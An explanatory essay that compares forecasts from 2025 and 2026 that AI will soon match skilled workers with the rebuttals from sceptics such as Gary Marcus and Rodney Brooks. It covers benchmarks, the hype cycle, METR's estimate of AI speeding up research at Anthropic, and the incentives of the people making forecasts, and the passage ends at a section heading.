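# Will AI soon match skilled people? The claim and its rebuttals compared with the record

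## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT write prose and computer code, produce images and carry out office tasks when asked in ordinary language. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of several companies that build these systems and some independent forecasters predicted that AI would soon do most creative and technical work as well as skilled people. Some critics say the companies exaggerate what their systems can do. Others largely accept the claims about ability but expect firms, laws and habits to change so slowly that the effects will take decades.

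The prediction has no standard wording, so two people can easily argue about it while talking about different things.

### Three predictions and a reply

In 2025 Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, predicted that by 2026 an AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Jessica Taylor, who collects AI forecasts every year, quotes him in *2025 in AI predictions*.

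Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a similar forecast to the Financial Times in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In the fuller wording given by The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he expected human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks", and full automation within 12 to 18 months of most of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. The 18 months end in August 2027. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Suleyman had walked back the comments by June 2026. On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital, meaning anything that does not require shaping atoms, at a superhuman level.

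Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such forecasts, replied two days later in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). He recalled that in April 2024 Musk had expected AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and said Musk had now simply moved the date. Marcus had offered a million-dollar bet against each version of the forecast and heard nothing back. He also objected that AI systems still make things up, while people mostly do not, and that the smartest people can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

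### Which work, which standard, how reliably, by when

Two more forecasts from Taylor's collection help show how much the wording varies. One is from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the other is from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Speaker and date | Work | Standard | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, 2025 | Any job done through a screen | Better, faster and cheaper than a person | 2026 |
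| Amodei, 2025 | Almost all tasks | Better than almost all humans | 2027 or 2028, "quite likely" |
| Patel, 2025 | One small business's taxes, from chasing receipts to filing | A competent general manager with a week to do it | 2028, as a median guess |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most professional tasks at a computer | Human-level | February to August 2027 |
| Musk, August 2026 | Anything digital | Superhuman | End of 2027 |

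Mostaque spoke of jobs and Suleyman of tasks, which is a large difference because a job bundles many tasks. An AI could take over most of what an accountant does at a keyboard, and people could still need the accountant. Musk's claim also became broader within weeks. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported that by late September he was predicting AI would outperform humans in all fields by 2027 or 2028.

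"Human-level" can mean the level of an average worker, a skilled professional or the best expert alive, and these are very different standards. In 2025 Anthropic used the highest one when it said it expected systems by late 2026 or early 2027 that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Marcus's reply also uses more than one standard. Employers expect ordinary staff not to invent facts, while almost nobody can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel. Marcus acknowledges a similar mix in the ten test challenges he put to the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in 2024, some of which ordinary people could meet and others only exceptional ones. The novel is a fair objection to Musk, who promised superhuman performance at everything digital, but a weak one to Suleyman, since a system could match a competent marketing writer without being able to write a great novel.

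None of the five speakers gives a success rate, which may be the most important omission. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish without error about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. A system may therefore be able to do a task years before people can hand the task over to it. In one forecast from Taylor's collection, AI systems reach two-week tasks at 50% reliability around the start of 2028. In another, by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, models are capable of automating any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028. The dates are similar, but the abilities are very different, because a system that fails half the time is far from able to replace an employee.

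A 50% failure rate matters less when the work is easy to check. Programmers can often run tests on code, and mathematicians can have a computer check a formal proof. For verifiable tasks like these, a user can ask for five attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one of the five will pass 97% of the time. Choosing a research direction or an advertising campaign is a judgement task, with no quick or clear check, so extra attempts only give the user more options to weigh.

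Forecasters differ widely in how confident they are of their deadlines. Patel's 2028 is a median, so he thought a later date as likely as an earlier one. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to replace people more cheaply in most jobs, weighting jobs by the power they carry. Douglas used "near guaranteed" for 2027–2028 and then again for the end of the decade, so it is unclear how sure he was of the earlier date. If no such AI exists in January 2029, anyone who promised it outright by then will have been wrong, whereas Critch allowed a 25% chance that his forecast would fail.

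### Capability, use and economic effect

Suleyman's forecast contains two claims. The first, that AI will reach human-level performance, is about capability, meaning what an AI system can do when set up properly. The second, that AI will fully automate lawyers' and accountants' tasks, is about use, because law firms and accountants would have to hand the tasks over. Economists call the spread of a technology into everyday use diffusion. Economic effect, meaning changes in output, profits, wages and employment, is separate from both.

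In 2024 and 2025, generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) had high test scores and many users, but company returns looked much weaker. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a survey of the evidence by a European think tank, reports that AI models had passed human performance on tests of image classification, visual reasoning and English understanding, and were catching up fast in competition mathematics. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. The research firm Gartner put average spending on generative AI initiatives at $1.9 million in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of the managers in charge of AI said their chief executives were happy with the return, according to figures in eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025). Executives' happiness is a soft measure, partly because it depends on how much they had hoped for. Still, predicting large profits from the test scores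 or user numbers would have been wrong for most of these firms.

With newer products, the gap appears earlier, between what they can do and how much organisations use them. Gartner (2026) found in October that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, systems that use tools over many steps to finish a task, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls, only some of which have to do with what the agents can do.

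A person can therefore rate AI's capability highly and still expect its near-term effects to be modest. In 2025, for example, the researcher Matthew Barnett expected *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, to look roughly correct until around 2029. In the same forecast, he expected no year of US economic growth above 15% through 2029 and no halving of the share of Americans in the labour force. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that opponents of the company leaders often cite, puts transformative economic and social impacts decades away. Because that claim is about AI's effects, a test of what a model can do would not refute it.

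### What each kind of evidence can settle

Most evidence on capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark gives repeatable scores, but it becomes saturated when the top systems all score too high for it to distinguish them. CFG notes that companies can also tune a model to a particular test or publish only their best results. Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. For these reasons, CFG puts more trust in direct comparisons of AI with human experts on real tasks, and in successful deployments.

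A time horizon summarises the results of such tests as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The stated rate makes the measure useful here because the company leaders' forecasts don't give one. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A poor result may come from a poor scaffold, which is why capability is defined as performance with proper set-up.

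A demonstration presents an AI result for which the presenter chose the task, the attempt or the conditions. An honest demonstration proves that the result is possible, but it cannot show how often the system succeeds, because the audience does not see the attempts that the presenter left out. Similarly, a single failure that circulates as a joke, such as a chatbot's inability to count the letter r in "strawberry", shows that a weakness exists but is little evidence of how the system does on other work.

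CFG argues that anyone interested in AI's power to transform society should look at what AI does best, not what it does worst, since people will use it where it is strongest. This is reasonable for judging, say, whether AI will speed up protein research, but wrong for judging whether AI can do a whole job, because its weakest skill among those the job requires sets the limit.

Evidence on use comes from surveys and usage records. Evidence on economic effect comes from company accounts and statistics on productivity, pay and employment. Neither can replace a capability test. A hospital may not use an excellent system for legal reasons, and a firm may buy a poor one because its competitors did.

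### The hype cycle and what happened when researchers checked it

People often use the hype cycle as a shortcut for judging claims like this one. The model, which the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995, charts expectations of a new technology over time in five phases. In the first, the "innovation trigger", a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking. Expectations then run ahead of proof, up to a "peak of inflated expectations", and fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early users report poor performance and low returns. They partly recover on the "slope of enlightenment", as firms work out what the technology is good for, and mainstream adoption takes off on the "plateau of productivity".

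Gartner has applied the model to AI every year. In mid-2025 it placed generative AI past the peak and heading for the trough, and AI agents at the peak (Gartner, 2025). Enthusiasts can read the trough as a stage before certain recovery, and sceptics as the start of a lasting decline. Both readings assume that technologies follow the curve.

On the whole, technologies do not follow the hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for the pattern and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. They suggested keeping the idea of peak, disappointment and recovery but perhaps dropping the hype cycle model itself. Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming became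 so common that nobody remarks on it, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition, which had looked almost finished, needed decades more. Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle, in a passage David Gerard quotes in a critique of the model. Mullany argued that people believe otherwise because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember past predictions as better than they were.

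*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to wide adoption. Cloud computing, for example, rose without a bust. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If all we know about a technology is that it is in the trough, its chance of recovery is about 40%, which is weak support for either reading.

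These checks rely heavily on where Gartner's analysts placed each technology, so they test the charts' consistency better than they test whether public expectations rose and fell. Studies using other methods still support the same conclusion. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente and colleagues, 2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity and found that patterns of hype vary a lot. *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature and reported flaws in the model's methods and information gathering, along with some benefits.

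*Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez, 2026) directly tested Gartner's placement of generative AI in the trough, using data that anyone can check. According to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, the indicators were venture capital, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. Media attention fluctuated and web traffic dipped in mid-2023, perhaps because students were on holiday, but the overall trend was strong growth. This counts against the claim that interest had collapsed, but it cannot show that the interest was justified, since investment and attention also grow during a bubble.

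### Why "hype or real" is two questions

The vertical axis of Gartner's chart measures expectations, not what the technology can do. Expectations are inflated when they exceed what a technology delivers, which can happen whether the technology is standing still or improving quickly. In two past booms, investors were right about the technology but wrong about prices or timing. Britain's railway mania ended in a stock-market crash, after which the companies used the capital they had raised to build a national network. In the crash of 2000, 135 large internet companies failed, but telecoms firms had already laid much of the fibre-optic cable that today's internet runs on.

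The word "hype" adds to the confusion. When CFG's researchers asked colleagues and experts what they meant by "AI hype", some talked about start-up valuations, some about companies that put an AI label on ordinary products, and others about the timing of new capabilities. One academic definition that CFG cites counts any claim about AI's performance as hype if it lacks rigorous support. By that definition, an unsupported forecast is hype even if it later comes true.

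Taylor's collection includes forecasts that were wrong in both directions. In 2023 Taylor guessed that AI in 2025 would still fail at something close to a word puzzle that people find easy. She later marked the guess false, having underestimated the progress of language models. The same list includes Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which she scored as mostly false.

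## The case that AI will match skilled people within a few years

People who expect AI to match skilled workers within a few years mostly argue from a trend. AI capability has risen for years, and the factors driving it are still growing. None of the many obstacles critics have named has stopped the rise so far. If it continues, AI will pass skilled people at one kind of work after another, probably before 2030. The forecasters with the earliest dates add that the rise is getting steeper, because AI now does part of the research that improves AI.

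### The trend and what keeps it going

Researchers track AI progress by combining many benchmarks into a single index. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Epoch AI tried fitting different curves to three measures of capability and found that two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. The rise in capability is therefore well supported, but the size of any acceleration depends on the measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has also found that time horizons on software tasks are lengthening quickly.

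Several inputs drive the rise, starting with money. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Revenue pays for compute, the computing power used to train and run models.

Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credits them with most of the recent growth in capability. He has seen data that outsiders have not. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some that set new records. Kaplan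 still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

Developers also improve models in the second stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and researchers score it by its "loss", where lower is better. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for results such as solving a science problem or writing working code. In Kaplan's figures, as Radar Digital reports them, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. In the same figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The comparison between models is rough because the test set-ups differed.

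These figures help explain why the trend has continued despite predictions that it would stall. When more pretraining brought smaller gains, developers could turn to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. They have since made the models into agents, which can correct their own mistakes while they work. To show that progress will stop, a critic has to show that all of these methods will stop producing gains at about the same time.

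The inputs to AI progress depend on one another, so several might slow down together more easily than one would expect. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. If compute stopped growing, some of the algorithmic gains would probably stop too. Faster improvement in an input also doesn't always make models improve faster. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the company's capability scores have not accelerated to match.

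The lack of a barrier so far is decent evidence about the next year or two, but weaker evidence about 2030. The argument is also incomplete because the index doesn't define which score would match, for example, a skilled accountant, so a forecaster has to decide.

### Who expects it, and when

The most detailed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives dates for two milestones. The first, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached when a leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The second, a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

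Leaders at the AI companies mostly talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records a newer, shorter estimate from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind. Shane Legg, another co-founder, gave odds for what he calls "Minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the thinking a typical person can, according to Digg (2026).

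| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "Likely" in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years away, so late 2028 to late 2029 |
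| Heads of three AI companies, by April 2025 | AGI | Within five years |

Legg and the AI Futures Project use the same deadline but different standards for what AI must be able to do, and the level of a skilled professional falls somewhere between those standards. If both forecasts are right, the chance that AI matches skilled professionals before 2028 is roughly 50%, with wide uncertainty. Suleyman and Musk are more confident and give less reasoning for their forecasts.

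The AI Futures Project has quickly brought its forecasts forward. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest of the three, then gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all three thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The biggest single reason was a METR assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier.

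Lifland and colleagues arrived at 2027 by several methods. If progress continues at its recent pace, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives between July and September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating the productivity gains that researchers report for themselves gives mid-2028. Most of the methods start from figures about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

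### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they compared growth in the models' AECI scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. They estimated that the newer rate was 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

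METR calls the result highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) observes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. It is weaker evidence about judgement tasks, which make up a large part of most skilled jobs.

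METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The measured pace is 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues also arrive at 1.7. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

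When a model and a noisy measurement disagree that much, it is reasonable to doubt the measurement as well as the model. If METR had found 1.3, the low end of what it considers plausible, AI's contribution would be about 1.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have expected the larger number.

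METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors. As Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redactions cover METR's grounds for crediting AI with the speed-up. They also cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks, none of which METR found likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

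Two outside writers have proposed other explanations. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but did in late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, arriving later. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. The disagreement is over what has kept the pace high since then.

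The other explanation is that researchers had more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but experiment compute is a separate budget. However, a company has good reason to give researchers more compute when they become more productive. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause.

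More data should help to separate these explanations. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's trend line should bend once and then stay straight. If AI is speeding up its own improvement, the line should keep getting steeper, and other companies that rely heavily on AI should see something similar.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress by October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, and the lab attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

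On 29 November The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark and the October finding could both be true. AI might do a large share of the work while the lab moves at its old speed, if improvements have become harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind. Still, the October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it is based on measurements. The evidence for a large AI-driven speed-up currently comes mainly from one company.

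### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Anthropic says its staff were producing about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that this does not make them eight times as productive, though some METR colleagues disagree with the analysis.

When AI speeds up only the coding part of research, the overall gain is smaller than the gain in coding. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half on other tasks, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, a week's work takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of a week, so the researcher is 16/9, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

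Research also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in software, meaning algorithms and training methods, is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers work 1.8 times as fast but compute for experiments stays fixed, software progresses about 1.4 times as fast (1.8^0.55). Companies also train models with more compute each year, so software is only part of overall progress. If it accounts for 60% of the total, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast (0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 1).

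| What AI speeds up | Researchers' speed | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, by 8 times | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Coding, without limit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Everything researchers do, by 10 times | 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The 50% and 60% shares are illustrative, but moderate changes to them do not alter the pattern. On these assumptions, faster coding alone cannot double overall progress.

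Cotra works backwards from the doubling and reaches a similar result. For AI to double overall progress, software progress would have to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), guessed that researchers working about 3.5 times as fast would double the output of research and development. Much of the difference is probably because Cotra is asking about all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. For software progress alone, Greenblatt's formula also gives a doubling from a 3.5-fold gain in labour.

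If AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's progress, as METR estimates, it must therefore have sped up most of what the company's researchers do, including judgement tasks such as deciding which experiment to run. Informal reports from Anthropic staff, which put the gain from internal models at about twelvefold, are consistent with this. But people are poor at estimating such gains. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rated even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

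The eightfold rise in code is hard to interpret for a related reason. If the other half of a researcher's work were a strict bottleneck, useful code could not have more than doubled. So either the bottleneck is less strict or much of the extra code adds little to research. Kwa mentions the second possibility, reasoning that letting an AI write code is fun.

If the large speed-up is real, it could compound, because faster research produces better AI researchers. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project's straight-line method reaches 2027 without the loop, but only if the recent pace at Anthropic is real and lasts. Without that pace, the case that AI will match skilled people rests on the older trend, which points to dates closer to Hassabis's.

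### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of the people making these forecasts would profit if others believed them, because investors pay more for a company they expect to automate most office work. Suleyman and Musk run businesses that sell AI, and Hassabis and Legg work for one. Anthropic is selling shares, and its filing for the sale told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

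AI companies' incentives do not all favor exaggerating progress, and in 2026 Anthropic reported a gain from AI short of a doubling when a company selling hype would have rounded up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. The company's public risk report of August 2026 described the gain as large but below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the July models might already have crossed the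 threshold.

The forecasters outside the companies have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in advanced AI development, and short timelines make a pause more urgent. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it used free tokens (credit for running the company's models) and depends on AI companies for access. Prominent sceptics have staked their reputations on AI falling short.

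A bare forecast is weaker evidence when the speaker profits from it. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought it 50% likely that AGI was near should raise that to about 53% after the announcement. The announcement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 50%. It is therefore a mistake to treat such a forecast as expert testimony, or to treat it as false because the speaker profits from it.

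Evidence that outsiders can check, such as the score on a test they can repeat, is just as informative when it comes from people who hope for a particular result. Outsiders cannot yet check much of the evidence on AI speeding up AI research, because Anthropic holds the data and decides what to redact. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to bringing in evaluators from several outside organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

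## The case that current AI will fall short of skilled people

Forecasts that AI will soon match skilled people rely on capability scores that keep rising. Gary Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, two of the best-known sceptics, doubt that these scores show what AI could do in a skilled job. Neither says that AI will never match skilled people.

### What Marcus and Brooks currently claim

Marcus's main claim is that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, cannot reach human-level intelligence on their own by learning to predict the next word in a text. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reports that he thinks a different approach might. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines a neural network with explicit rules and logic like those in ordinary software, and he complains that the rush into LLMs takes resources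 from such alternatives. He is less definite about timing. In *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)* (April 2026), he wrote that the obstacles to replacing workers would probably be overcome someday, but most likely only after radical advances that "could be a decade or more away".

Brooks's claims are mostly about time. He has worked in AI for fifty years and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. His *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025) covers only the period up to the start of 2036. In it, he predicted that useful LLM products would need a lot of machinery around the model to keep it "boxed in". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he granted that coding assistants had made real progress, in a field he called high impact but narrow. His essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (1 August 2026) is mainly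 about how slowly technologies spread. He comes closest to saying "never" about a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does, which he predicts will not arrive "in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

Fortune (2026) put Marcus in a "patient" camp with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expect technical gaps and organisational difficulties to slow adoption. These objections differ, because a better method invented in 2027 would remove Marcus's main objection but not the organisational difficulties.

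### Performance and competence

The first law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* is that people who see an AI system do one task immediately estimate its competence at related tasks, and usually estimate far too high. The same inference works well when people judge other people. Someone who can explain a tax rule clearly can usually apply it to an odd case too, and will notice if the client has forgotten a document. In an interview that OODA Loop quotes, Brooks said people are too optimistic about AI because "they use a model of a person's performance on a task".

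In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), Brooks applied this to LLMs. Fluent people can usually reason and tell true from false, so a fluent program seems able to do any job that needs fluency, which covers most office work. His first use of ChatGPT shows how this inference can fail. He was adapting a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to Apple's new chips. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions with function names that fitted Apple's conventions perfectly, but the functions did not exist. A programmer who knew the conventions that well would almost certainly have known which functions were real.

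If Brooks is right, success on one test should be a poor guide to success on a similar one. Two results that circulated in spring 2026 fit this well. Fortune reports that on a 220-task subset of OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, whose professional tasks take people seven hours on average, expert judges preferred the newest models' work to human work 83% of the time. Marcus cites the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on jobs that a person could do entirely over the internet. The agents adequately completed fewer than 4.5% of them. Although the two tests apply different standards and may not have used the same models, it is hard to imagine a human professional getting both scores.

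The usual answer is that forecasters now combine many benchmarks instead of generalising from one performance. This helps, but benchmarks share gaps. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* criticises studies for almost always reporting accuracy alone. Researchers rarely repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, or reword it in ways that would not affect a person. An examiner can skip these checks with human candidates, because a person who passes the exam will usually pass a reworded version.

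Brooks's law describes how observers misjudge machines, so it sets no limit on what machines can do. It also applies to failures: miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is much weaker evidence of broader inability in an LLM than in a person.

Brooks went further in the same essay and wrote that LLMs "cannot reason at all". He argued that people who call what LLMs do "reasoning but different" grossly mispredict how well the technology will work. Judged by its predictions, his own view did badly in 2026, because someone who believed LLMs could not reason would not have expected them to prove new theorems.

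### Problems unlike the training data

Marcus argues that a neural network does well on problems that resemble its training examples and badly on others. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he traced the argument to an experiment he ran in 1998. He trained a network to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary. A person would soon see the rule and copy odd numbers as well. The network got odd numbers wrong because the last digit had been 0 in every training example, and training it on more even numbers would not have helped.

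LLMs train on so much text that most questions resemble something in it. Marcus thinks this hides the weakness but doesn't fix it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, also by Mitchell, describes a test in which Apple researchers varied school arithmetic problems. In one variation, a question about how many kiwis a boy had picked over three days included the irrelevant detail that five of them were a bit smaller than average. All the models did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems. Those models are now old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But concern about the weakness also comes from inside the industry. In the same article, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

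This argument has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, neural networks can only rearrange what is close to their training data, so they should never solve a problem that has defeated human experts. AI systems refuted this in 2026 by producing new mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes result described in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had been skeptical of generative AI, learned in March that Anthropic's Claude had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (Willison, 2026).

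In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus called the result impressive but objected that "we have a numerator but not a denominator", since outsiders did not know how many attempts had failed. But a single success is enough to refute the strong form, however many other attempts failed.

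The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's full output, attributed the success to great patience and a wide knowledge of existing techniques. The model kept pursuing approaches that a person might have dismissed. Much of what skilled people do is combining known techniques, so even if the model was still combining familiar pieces, as a defender of Marcus could say, that limit would not keep AI out of their jobs.

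The weak form of the argument is that neural networks generalise less reliably than people and need far more examples, so developers have to train them separately for many kinds of work. The uneven 2026 results fit this, and mathematical proofs do not count against it.

### Whether symbolic tools deserve the credit

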